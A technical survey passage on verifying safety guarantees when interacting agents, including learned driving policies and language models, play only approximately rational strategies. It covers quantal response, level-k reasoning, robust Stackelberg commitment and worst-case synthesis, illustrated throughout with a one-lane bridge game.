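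The bound applies to a given ego strategy and assumes nothing about which errors are more likely. Quantal response models add the assumption that an agent makes an error less often the more payoff it would lose. In robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the ego agent instead chooses its strategy, allowing for every nearly best reply.

### Violations that cost the counterpart nothing

If the counterpart loses nothing by violating the property, g is zero and even a perfectly rational counterpart may violate it. For example, if insurance raises the other vehicle's payoff for a crash to 0.5, the same as for yielding, a counterpart that crashes into the ego vehicle every time has no regret. If the payoff for a crash is 0.6, as in the earlier example of a mistaken reward, g is negative, and training the counterpart to be more rational makes crashes more frequent.

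This problem is likely to be common, because many properties depend on things that don't affect the counterpart's reward. For example, a yielding vehicle might get the same reward for stopping in its lane as for stopping on a cycle path. Even an optimal policy could then block the path. A small penalty may not prevent this either. If blocking the path reduces the vehicle's reward by 0.01, a policy with a regret of 0.01 can block it every time.

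When the payoffs favor neither action, irrelevant details can determine an agent's choice. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models on matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two actions, and one wins if the actions match while the other wins if they differ. In the symmetric version, neither action is better in equilibrium. When the models played the side that wins by matching and reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose the action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. Their choices looked balanced overall only because Foster listed each action first equally often.

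### When near-equilibria stay close to equilibria

Verifiers often want to prove a property for exact equilibria and then extend it to agents that are only approximately in equilibrium. This requires every profile with low regret to lie near an exact equilibrium. Balcan and Braverman (2018), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, call a two-player game (ε, Δ)-*approximation stable* if every ε-equilibrium is within distance Δ of some Nash equilibrium. The distance between two strategies is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, and the distance between two profiles is the larger of the two players' distances.

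In one of their examples, each player has a good action that earns 1 and a bad action that earns 1 − ε₀, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is for both to play the good action. A player with regret of at most ε can play the bad action with probability up to ε/ε₀, which is the earlier bound with g = ε₀. If ε₀ is 0.5, every 0.01-equilibrium is within 0.02 of the exact one.

Suppose two players in Balcan and Braverman's public goods game can each contribute a whole number of dollars from 0 to 99, and each gets back 75 cents for every dollar that either contributes. Contributing a dollar costs a player 25 cents, so the only equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing. Balcan and Braverman divide the payoffs by the number of actions, here 100, so each dollar contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.0025. If both players always contribute four dollars, each has a regret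 of 0.01. This profile is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium, but its distance from the exact equilibrium is 1, the largest possible. The property "nobody contributes", which holds in the exact equilibrium, fails every time in this approximate one.

The stricter definition doesn't help here, because the players only ever contribute four dollars, and the payoff from doing so is within 0.01 of the best. The difficulty comes from finely graded actions, where neighbouring choices have almost the same payoff. Steering and acceleration are also finely graded, so a driving policy with low regret may drive quite differently from a perfectly rational one.

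Balcan and Braverman also prove that a profile is a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium exactly when it is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε. A verifier therefore cannot distinguish a counterpart that is slightly irrational in this strict sense from a perfectly rational one whose payoffs it has slightly wrong. A proof that covers either case also covers the other, which is useful because engineers rarely know a counterpart's payoffs exactly.

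Even in a stable game, the equilibrium closest to the agents' behavior may be unsafe. Every 0.01-equilibrium of the simultaneous bridge game is within about 0.02 of one of its three exact equilibria, but in one of those the vehicles crash in 36% of meetings. A verifier would first have to show that the property holds in every exact equilibrium. Small deviations also add up over time. A counterpart that yields in 98% of meetings is only 0.02 away from one that always yields, but it fails to yield about once in every 50 meetings.

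Measuring stability is also hard. For games where the players' payoffs always sum to the same total, Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that estimates how tightly the approximate equilibria cluster around a single exact one. The exponent in its running time grows as 1/ε², which makes it impractical for an ε of 0.000005.

### How close current models come to equilibrium play

The most detailed recent measurements come from language models playing card games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so that models can't rely on memorised solutions. They sampled 12,351 games, kept the 2,000 that passed checks such as a limit on length and a fair balance between the seats, and selected 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches against one another. Each match was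 a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games, and ten models played against it. The five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips.

Breaking even is weaker evidence of equilibrium play than it seems. When an equilibrium opponent randomises in a zero-sum game, several of the player's actions usually have the same expected payoff, so the player loses nothing by always choosing one of them. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even on average against an opponent who randomises equally, but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the habit.

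Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the regret of 66,306 decisions from the tournament, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. On the easiest third of the games, 98% of the frontier models' decisions had no regret. This fell to 93% on the hardest third, although the researchers could calculate regret for only two of the 16 games in that group. For the weakest models, the share fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra did best, with no regret in 99.1% of its decisions. If its errors were independent, it would still have about a 60% chance of making at least one decision with regret in 100. Few of those errors would matter for safety in a real application, but a guarantee that a single error can break would need a much lower error rate.

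None of the models randomised as the equilibrium does. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium mixes several actions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of them. In these games, an opponent who knew a model's habits in those situations could have gained little from them, an average of 0.06 chips per deal against the top group and 0.13 against the weakest models. Against GPT-6 Astra, the gain was only about 0.02. These figures are for a model that plays perfectly everywhere else, so they leave out its other mistakes.

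Predictability can lead to larger losses in other games. Foster also tested versions of matching pennies in which one way of matching pays extra. In equilibrium, the player who wants to match should still choose each action half the time, because any other mixture would let the opponent predict the choice. With the largest prize, all six models chose the better-paid action in at least 95% of replies. Human subjects in an earlier experiment did much the same. Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium probabilities in all 16 sampled replies, then argued for a single action.

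The models had trouble randomizing even when the prompt gave them the probabilities. When told to choose one action with a probability of two thirds, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely action. Access to a random number generator reduced the average error in this task from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in the game itself, some models often did not use the generator. An informed opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

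Suppose two copies of a model meet at the bridge. Both calculate the randomised equilibrium, in which each vehicle goes with probability 0.6, and both then take the more likely action, which is to go. They crash every time instead of in 36% of meetings, and each has a regret of 0.5.

Repeated play may bring language models closer to equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers models that form a hypothesis about their opponent's strategy from past play and respond to it. Under its assumptions, such agents eventually come close to equilibrium play in an infinitely repeated game, at least in the situations that arise. But "close" again means within some ε, so the ε/g bound still applies, and a vehicle can crash long before play gets that close.

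### Agents that do better than equilibrium

Agents that depart from equilibrium sometimes earn more than they would in it, so these departures are not errors in the usual sense. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 53,000 one-shot games between copies of the same language model. Each copy had instructions to maximise its own reward and knew that the others ran the same model, but the copies could not communicate. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium.

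Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest of the 13 models, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven game types. In the prisoner's dilemma, where refusing to cooperate always earns a player more, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. The only equilibrium in that game is mutual refusal, so a positive score means that the models sometimes cooperated, which is a dominated action. A proof that assumes equilibrium play or admissible strategies would not cover these models.

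Expecting a copy to think alike helps when both players should do the same thing, but it can hurt when they should do different things, as at the bridge. In games that reward choosing different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Teams of two or three agents also did poorly. With three actions to choose from, nearly all the models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only open-weight models in teams because running the two strongest models would have cost too much. Those two might do better.

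Agents can also learn to cooperate during play. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. In another version, the agents played ten rounds, and the prompt explained that everyone would gain if everyone bid less. In one run, two agents cut their bids from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.2 by the third round, so the seller's revenue fell from 1.0 to 0.3. If the ego system is the auction and it is guaranteed a revenue of at least 0.8 in equilibrium, these bidders break that guarantee while increasing their own profits.

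The same happened when two agents acted as competing firms that chose how much to produce. Both started at the equilibrium output of 5 units and by the fifth round had cut it to 3.75, the level that maximised their joint profit. By the payoff formula in the paper, each firm then earned about 28.1, but could have earned about 31.6 in that round by producing more. That difference is a large regret for a single round, though some of the restraint may have been rational. When the researchers made one firm overproduce, the other raised its output in response, then cut it again once the first backed down.

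Yao and colleagues model such an agent as maximising its own payoff plus a weight θ times the payoffs of the others, with a further term that discourages unequal actions. If we ignore that last term, such a counterpart would be safer at the bridge. A crash lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and the ego vehicle's by 1, so g rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + θ. If θ is 1, a counterpart with a regret of 0.01 can crash in at most 0.7% of meetings instead of 2%. If insurance covers the counterpart's own loss, g is θ instead of zero.

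However, the agents' θ was not stable. It fell sharply after a rival broke the pattern of cooperation. When several agents could see only their combined output, they stopped cooperating and behaved erratically. θ also fell as the game neared its end, and in the last round the agent played its best response, which corresponds to a θ of zero.

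## Models of bounded rationality

Proofs about rational counterparts cover only exact best responses, so they do not apply to a policy with even a small average loss. A *model of bounded rationality* instead includes the counterpart's mistakes, and the verifier proves the guarantee for the set C of behaviours that the model allows. Economists developed most of these models to explain how people play games in laboratories, so whether a trained network's behaviour belongs to C is an empirical question.

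### Quantal response

An agent that follows *quantal response* usually chooses good actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. In the most common form, the probability of an action a depends on its expected payoff u(a):

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / (the sum of exp(λ × u(b)) over all available actions b)

The number λ measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 the agent picks every action equally often, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches a best response.

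Suppose the ego vehicle has committed to GO. The other vehicle earns 0.5 by yielding and 0 by going, so it goes with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5λ)). The vehicle that yields 98% of the time fits this formula with a λ of about 7.8, which makes yielding 49 times as likely as going. If the stakes double, so that the vehicle loses 1 instead of 0.5 by going, yielding becomes 49² (about 2,400) times as likely as going, and the vehicle goes in only about 0.04% of meetings. Low regret alone supports a much weaker prediction, because the ε/g bound allows a counterpart with a regret of 0.01 to go in up to 1% of meetings at the doubled stakes.

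*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) defines quantal response as choosing the best action after adding random noise to each action's payoff. Costly mistakes are rare because they require unusually large noise. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) derives the exponential formula differently, by assuming the agent maximises its expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of its strategy, which measures how random the strategy is. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a similar entropy bonus to keep a policy exploring. In a one-shot game, a policy that perfectly optimised such an objective would be an exact quantal response. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect trained networks to fit the model.

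For a fixed λ, C contains only one response to each ego strategy, so a verifier would normally allow every λ above some minimum. Every action still has a positive probability, so the proof can limit how often a committed ego vehicle crashes but can't rule out a crash. Keeping the chance of a crash below 0.001 over 100 meetings requires a λ of at least 23. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates of λ from 4 to 16 for people, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. At the bridge, those values give failure rates from 12% down to 0.03% per meeting.

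In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every agent responds to the others in this noisy way. Incompatible conventions are still a problem. At a λ of 7.8, the simultaneous bridge game has two such equilibria in which one vehicle nearly always goes and the other nearly always holds back, and the vehicles crash in about 2% of meetings. In a third equilibrium, each vehicle goes 57% of the time, and they crash in 33% of meetings.

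### Level-k reasoning

*Level-k* models limit how far ahead an agent reasons. A level-0 player chooses at random, and for k ≥ 1, a level-k player plays a best response to level k − 1.

In the simultaneous bridge game, a level-0 vehicle goes half the time. Going against it earns 0.5 and waiting earns 0.375, so a level-1 vehicle goes. A level-2 vehicle expects this and waits, a level-3 vehicle goes, and the pattern alternates from there. An ego vehicle at level 2 is therefore safe with a level-1 counterpart, but one at level 3, despite reasoning further, crashes every time because both vehicles go. If the verifier knows only that the counterpart is at level 1 or level 2, the counterpart could take either action, and WAIT is again the only safe choice. In the commitment version, every counterpart at level 1 or above yields to a committed GO because it doesn't have to predict the ego vehicle's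 action.

The *cognitive hierarchy* model assumes that each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, whose frequencies follow a Poisson distribution. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses an average level of 1.5, a value from earlier experiments with people. In such a population, about 59% of vehicles would go, close to the 60% of the randomised equilibrium, and randomly paired vehicles would crash in about 35% of meetings. *Quantal level-k* models combine limited reasoning with noisy choice.

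### Robust commitment

A third approach lets the counterpart choose any *δ-best response*, which is an action whose payoff is less than δ below the best one. The ego system prepares for the worst of these actions. This approach makes no assumption about why mistakes happen or how often.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han et al., 2023) applies this idea to *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as in the commitment version of the bridge game. A *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* gives the leader the highest payoff it can guarantee when the follower picks the δ-best response that is worst for the leader. The same δ can account for the follower's errors, small errors in the leader's model of the follower's payoffs, and the follower's imperfect knowledge of the leader's strategy.

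How much the leader gives up for this protection depends on the *inducibility gap*, Δ. For each follower action, some leader strategy makes it better than every alternative by the widest margin, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. At the bridge, the ego vehicle makes YIELD most attractive to the follower by always going, with a margin of 0.5, and makes GO most attractive by always waiting, with a margin of 0.75, so Δ is 0.5.

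Gan and colleagues prove that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with what it could earn from a perfectly rational follower that breaks ties in its favour. The proof constructs a suitable strategy by mixing two others:

1. Let x be the leader's best strategy against a perfectly rational follower, and let j be the follower's response. Under x, no other action is better for the follower than j.
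2. Let y be a strategy under which j beats every other action by at least Δ. The definition of Δ ensures that y exists.
3. The leader plays x with probability 1 − δ/Δ and y with probability δ/Δ. Now j beats every other action by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, so j is the only δ-best response.
4. The leader still plays x with probability 1 − δ/Δ and earns its original payoff when it does. Since that payoff is at most 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ.

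In the bridge game the ego vehicle doesn't need to mix, because GO is both its best commitment and the strategy that most strongly favours yielding. Its guarantee depends on δ as follows:

| δ | Best commitment | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Always GO | 1 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | Always WAIT | 0.5 |
| Above 0.75 | GO with probability 0.2 | 0.4 |

Once δ exceeds 0.5, the counterpart may answer GO with GO. Waiting is then worth 0.5, because the counterpart's only δ-best response to waiting is still to go. Above 0.75, the counterpart may do anything. The sudden drop at 0.5 is consistent with Gan and colleagues' result that the guaranteed payoff changes continuously while δ is below Δ but can jump once δ reaches Δ. The strategy in the last row protects the ego vehicle's average payoff but allows crashes, which happen in 20% of meetings if the counterpart always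 goes. An ego vehicle that had to rule out crashes would always wait, and its guaranteed payoff would be only 0.25.

Mixing helps when the leader's best strategy leaves the follower almost indifferent. Suppose the ego vehicle is an inspection van that earns 1 when nobody is on the bridge and 0.8 when it crosses alone, and all other payoffs stay the same. The van wants the other vehicle to yield, but it also wants to go as rarely as possible. The other vehicle is willing to yield if the van goes at least 60% of the time, so in the standard solution the van goes exactly 60% of the time and earns 0.88. But the other vehicle then loses nothing by going instead, which would cut the van's payoff to 0.2. For a δ of 0.01, the proof's mixture raises the van's probability of going to 60.8%. Yielding is then better for the other vehicle by 0.01, and the van still earns 0.878.

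The other vehicle must also know the van's strategy accurately. Karabag and colleagues study followers that can only estimate the leader's strategy from its past actions, and show that a leader may do better with a less random strategy because it is easier to infer. After k meetings, an estimate of the van's strategy would typically be wrong by about 0.49/√k. Reducing this error to 0.008, the difference between 60% and 60.8%, would take about 3,700 meetings. Choosing a δ of 0.1 tolerates a much larger error and only slightly reduces what the van earns, to 0.864, with the van going 68% of the time. For an ego vehicle that always goes, the follower's estimate is exact after one meeting.

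The theorem doesn't cover the network that yields 98% of the time, because each mistake lowers the network's payoff by 0.5 and the theorem requires δ to be below 0.5. The ε/g bound still guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.98 for an ego vehicle that always goes.

Robust commitments are also harder to compute. A leader's best strategy against a perfectly rational follower can be found in polynomial time, but Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a robust strategy whose guarantee is within 1/(2n) of the best possible, where n is the number of follower actions. Their exact algorithm checks every set of actions that could be the δ-best responses, and there can be about 2ⁿ of these sets. This is easy for two actions but impractical for the 91 available to the driving policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained. Their approximation method runs in quasi-polynomial time, which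 grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. When δ is well below Δ, the mixture from the proof is an alternative that takes little computation.

### When the ego system is the bounded one

Some work on bounded rationality limits the ego system instead of the counterpart. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) studies games in which a controller and an opponent move simultaneously on a finite graph for infinitely many rounds. *Parity objectives* are goals that can express safety, liveness and fairness requirements. The controller may have limited memory and limited precision in its probabilities, because engineers can't build one that needs infinite amounts of either. The opponent has no such limits, so C contains every counterpart, including any learned policy.

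Chatterjee determines which games a controller can win under each combination of limits on memory and randomisation. If it can't randomise, memory doesn't help. If it can randomise with finite precision and must win with probability 1, it still needs no memory and can choose with equal probability among a suitable set of actions. With both unlimited memory and unlimited precision, it can win some games that it otherwise couldn't.

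In the repeated bridge game, the ego vehicle has no winning strategy for crossing without a crash, and how close it can get to certain success depends on the precision of its probabilities. Suppose it goes with probability 1% in each round until one vehicle crosses. Whenever the counterpart first goes, the ego vehicle has at most a 1% chance of going in the same round. If the counterpart never goes, the ego vehicle eventually crosses. It therefore succeeds with probability at least 99% against every possible counterpart. A smaller probability of going brings the guaranteed success probability as close to 100% as the designer likes, but not to 100%. If the controller can't use probabilities below 1/b, some counterpart can always make it crash with probability at least 1/b.

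This guarantee requires no evidence about how the counterpart learned to drive, but meeting it causes delay. An ego vehicle that goes 1% of the time takes an average of 100 rounds to cross when the counterpart always yields.

### Errors that don't depend on cost

Quantal response and δ-best response both assume that an agent's errors depend on how much payoff the agent loses by making them. A network's output layer often uses the same exponential formula as quantal response, but applies it to scores learned in training instead of to payoffs. The scores probably reflect payoffs fairly well in situations that were common in training, but they may not in rare situations, even when the stakes are high.

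Suppose the stakes double when the ego vehicle is a full bus, and the other vehicle's network met few buses in training. The network may treat the bus like any other vehicle and fail to yield 2% of the time, instead of the 0.04% that the fitted model predicts. In 1,000 such meetings it would cause about 20 crashes, where the model predicts less than one. High stakes and poor training coverage may often occur together, because a policy that learns to avoid dangerous situations gets little practice in them. The attack on KataGo, for example, found game-losing errors in a program that rarely makes them in ordinary play.

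A λ fitted to an overall error rate can also hide when the errors occur. If a network always fails to yield when the sun is low, and the sun is low in 2% of meetings, its λ would also be 7.8. The proof would then bound the crash rate at 2% in every meeting, even though the true rate when the sun is low would be 100%.

### Fits to language models

Much of the evidence on how well models of bounded rationality fit comes from language models, so it bears only indirectly on driving policies. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four open-weight models on all 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and strictly rank the four outcomes, with payoffs from 1 to 4 points. They estimated λ by assuming that each agent expected its opponent to choose at random, and separately fitted a quantal level-k model.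 They did the same for people who had played the same games.

| Agent | λ per point (95% interval) | λ if payoffs ran from 0 to 1 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.04 (1.77 to 2.40) | 6.1 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 1.92 (1.63 to 2.32) | 5.8 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | 1.89 (1.60 to 2.30) | 5.7 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.28) | 2.6 | 2.07 |
| People | 0.91 (0.82 to 0.99) | 2.7 | 1.03 |

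On games not used for fitting, quantal level-k predicted the choices of people and of the first three models better than six alternatives, including Nash equilibrium with a fixed 2% error rate. For GPT-OSS, the cognitive hierarchy model did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. These results are good evidence that the models of bounded rationality capture real features of average behaviour.

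The fitted λ is weaker evidence for a guarantee. GPT-OSS followed game theory's recommendations most closely yet had the lowest λ, because its choices depended less on the payoffs against a random opponent. A higher λ therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more rational agent. Ferraz and colleagues also ran the models without random sampling, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, and λ describes how answers varied across games and prompt formats. If λ predicts a 5% error rate, the model may make the error every time in some games and never in others. A counterpart that repeatedly meets the ego system in one of the games where the error occurs would fail every time.

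Absolute stakes may matter less than quantal response predicts. Foster multiplied every prize in matching pennies by ten. If an agent's beliefs about its opponent stay the same, quantal response predicts that an action it chose 40% of the time would drop below 2%. But no model's average choice frequency changed by more than 4.4 percentage points. The prizes were hypothetical and some choices were already close to certain, which may partly explain the small change. The models did respond strongly when one prize rose relative to the others, so they seem more sensitive to relative payoffs than to absolute ones.

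Some versions of quantal response make error rates independent of the scale of the payoffs. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) rescales the payoffs in each game to run from 0 to 1 before applying the formula, so that one λ is comparable across games. With this rescaling, doubling the stakes at the bridge would leave the failure rate at 2%. The versions with and without rescaling can fit the original observation equally well, but their predictions differ by a factor of about 50 when the stakes double, which is the case that matters.

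Foster also found effects that neither version includes. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning first, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often if the action was labeled Z rather than W.

The estimates of λ are fragile. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their earlier study of 1,855 interactions among seven LLMs. A limit on response length had caused some LLMs to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed actions. The payoffs used to estimate λ also differed from those in the bluffing game the LLMs had played. After corrections, a single number for each LLM's general tendency to bluff predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried. Rewording the prompt left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59% but raised GPT-4o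 mini's from 8% to at least 65%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer treat λ as a measure of rationality, only as a summary of behaviour with particular payoffs.

Part of the difficulty is that choices depend only on λ multiplied by the payoffs, so an agent with half the λ and twice the payoffs behaves identically. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) show how a leader can learn a follower's costs by choosing informative actions. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but they assume that the leader already knows λ. At the bridge, learning how a counterpart responds to GO would also require going, which risks a crash.

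Fitted reasoning levels also change with the setting. In *CHBench* (2025), giving language models a memory of earlier play made them more likely to fit levels above 0. A level measured in isolated games may therefore not apply to an agent that remembers earlier games.

The widest comparison, Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, recorded 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The study didn't estimate λ, but it scored each model's strategic depth using games that reward several steps of reasoning. These scores varied fairly little, from 0.54 to 0.90, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

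Quantal response cannot explain some of this behaviour at any λ, at least if the players care only about their own payoffs. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns a player less than defecting, so a quantal responder would cooperate at most half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of the study's ten-round cooperation games.

A verifier could include concern for others in the payoffs, but might have to measure that concern again for every new model. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. The figures for the frontier models are less precise because each model played only one trial per condition, against scripted opponents.

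### Allowing for behaviour near the model

No model predicts behavior exactly, so an ego system could prepare for other agents to deviate somewhat from the prediction. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent makes noisy choices and guards against unexpected behavior by the others.

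Each agent imagines an adversary that can replace the others' predicted behaviour q with any other behaviour p, but pays a penalty that grows with the difference between them. In the most common version, the agent's risk-adjusted payoff is the smallest possible value of

(expected payoff against p) + D(p, q)/τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number τ measures risk aversion. When τ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the agent considers only the prediction, and when τ is very large the agent prepares for the worst case. Each agent maximises its risk-adjusted payoff plus an entropy term that makes its choices noisy, as in quantal response.

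This definition guarantees that, against any behaviour p, the agent's expected payoff is at least its risk-adjusted payoff minus D(p, q)/τ. Suppose the ego vehicle always goes, the other vehicle is predicted to yield 98% of the time, and τ is 4. The risk-adjusted payoff is then about 0.82. If the other vehicle actually goes in 10% of meetings, the guaranteed payoff is about 0.80, and the true average is 0.90. If it always goes, the guarantee falls below zero and is useless, because no payoff in the game is negative.

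Gonzales and colleagues prove that this form of robustness includes, as a special case, preparing equally for every behaviour in a fixed set around the prediction. They extend it to games with many steps, where it also covers errors in the predicted transitions between states. In both cases, the result protects an agent's expected payoff against behaviour close to the equilibrium. It limits the probability of a particular event, such as a crash, only if that event lowers the payoff enough.

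They also prove that, under suitable conditions on the noise and risk aversion, small errors in the estimated payoffs cause only small changes in the equilibrium policy. Nash equilibria lack this property, as the tie between the two pure equilibria at the bridge showed. On coordination benchmarks, Gonzales and colleagues' algorithm performed about as well as Nash-based methods with its own training partners and was substantially more robust with partners from other runs. Their convergence proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, which may not hold for traffic.

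This stability depends on the game having only one equilibrium, but at the bridge a single equilibrium can also mean frequent crashes. The two vehicles are in identical positions, so both must go with the same probability in that equilibrium. Without risk aversion, there is only one equilibrium when λ is below about 3.2. Near that value, each vehicle goes 55% of the time and they crash in 30% of meetings. With extreme risk aversion and almost no noise, each vehicle goes only 20% of the time and they crash in 4% of meetings. Each is then guaranteed an average payoff of 0.4 whatever the other does, but if the other vehicle always goes, they still crash in 20% of meetings.

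## Guarantees against any opponent

Every model of bounded rationality excludes some behaviour from C, and a trained network may behave in one of the excluded ways. A verifier can remove this risk by letting C contain every possible counterpart, as in ordinary synthesis. The ego system then needs a winning strategy, and the proof has to cover all of that strategy's *outcomes*, which Brenguier (2013) defines in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* as the runs that can occur when the ego system follows the strategy.

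A learned policy needs no special treatment under this definition. At each step the network picks one of the available actions, so every run it can produce with the ego system is already among the outcomes. The proof therefore holds regardless of how often the network errs, what reward it learned from or which partners it trained with, and it still holds if the network is retrained. Errors don't add up over time, because the objective holds on every run, not just with high probability. With several counterparts, the outcomes include runs in which they all coordinate against the ego system.

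### Computing the winning region

The *winning region* of a game is the set of states from which the ego system has a winning strategy. For a safety property in a finite game, an algorithm can find this region by working backwards from failure:

1. Mark every state that violates the property as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, for every ego action, the counterpart has a response that leads to a lost state.
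3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. The unmarked states are the winning region.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the bridge on a road divided into cells. It moves at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step, and it can change its speed by one before each move. The other vehicle may drive onto the bridge at any moment, so the ego vehicle risks a crash whenever it enters.

The first pass of step 2 marks three states as lost: no cells left before the bridge at speed 2 or 3, and one cell left at speed 3. In each, the vehicle rolls onto the bridge even if it brakes. The second pass marks two cells left at speed 3, because braking from there leaves the vehicle at speed 2 with no cells left, which is already marked as lost. The third pass marks no new states. With three cells left at the top speed of 3, the vehicle is still in the winning region, because it can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, just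 short of the bridge.

The winning strategy is to choose any action that keeps the vehicle in the region whatever the counterpart does. Every state in the region has such an action, since step 2 would otherwise have marked the state as lost. From a lost state, every ego action has a response that leads to a violation or to a state marked in an earlier pass, so some counterpart can force a failure within a few steps. When the vehicles move simultaneously, that counterpart has to guess the ego vehicle's action, but a guarantee against every counterpart must hold even if the guess is correct.

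With good bookkeeping, the running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the game. The difficulty is the number of states. A vehicle with 100 possible positions and four speeds has 400 states, and five such vehicles together have about 10 trillion joint states.

### Worst-case payoff

In the analysis of robust commitment, whatever the other vehicle does, an ego vehicle can guarantee itself a payoff of 0.25 by always waiting, or an average of 0.4 by going 20% of the time. When the ego vehicle goes with probability p, its average payoff is 0.5 × (1 − p) if the other vehicle goes and p + 0.25 × (1 − p) if the other vehicle yields. The lower of these two payoffs is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.2, where both are 0.4.

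No counterpart can push the ego vehicle's average below 0.4, even if it knows that the ego vehicle goes 20% of the time, as long as it can't see each random draw before it acts. A counterpart that could see the draws could answer GO with GO and WAIT with YIELD, which would cut the average to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

A vehicle that follows this strategy can still crash, so a guaranteed average payoff is not a safety guarantee. If a crash gives the ego vehicle a payoff of −L instead of 0, the best worst-case strategy goes with probability 0.25/(1.25 + L). That is about 0.25% of meetings at L = 100, and it stays above zero for any finite L, so a larger penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A designer who wants no crashes has to impose that as a separate requirement.

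### A few arbitrary players among rational ones

A verifier can also take a middle course and assume that most counterparts are rational while a limited number may do anything. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes two properties that a strategy profile needs for this:

- It is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. (This is a different notion from the k-resilient systems in reactive synthesis, which recover from up to k broken assumptions.)
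- It is *t-immune* if the players who keep to their strategies are no worse off when up to t others deviate in any way.

A profile with both properties is a *(k,t)-robust equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium is the special case (1,0), which allows for one player seeking a gain and none behaving arbitrarily.

One of Halpern's examples shows why resilience matters. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. "Everyone picks 0" is a Nash equilibrium, because a single player who switches gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

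His bargaining example shows why resilience isn't enough. If all the agents stay at the bargaining table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, since nobody can do better than 2. But it is not even 1-immune, because if one agent leaves, everyone else drops from 2 to 0.

Learned policies could easily upset this equilibrium. Suppose each agent independently leaves by mistake 2% of the time. With 35 other agents, an agent that stays earns an average of 2 × 0.98³⁵, or about 0.99, so it would do better to leave and take 1. Rational agents who knew the error rate would therefore leave too, so a small error rate could end the bargaining.

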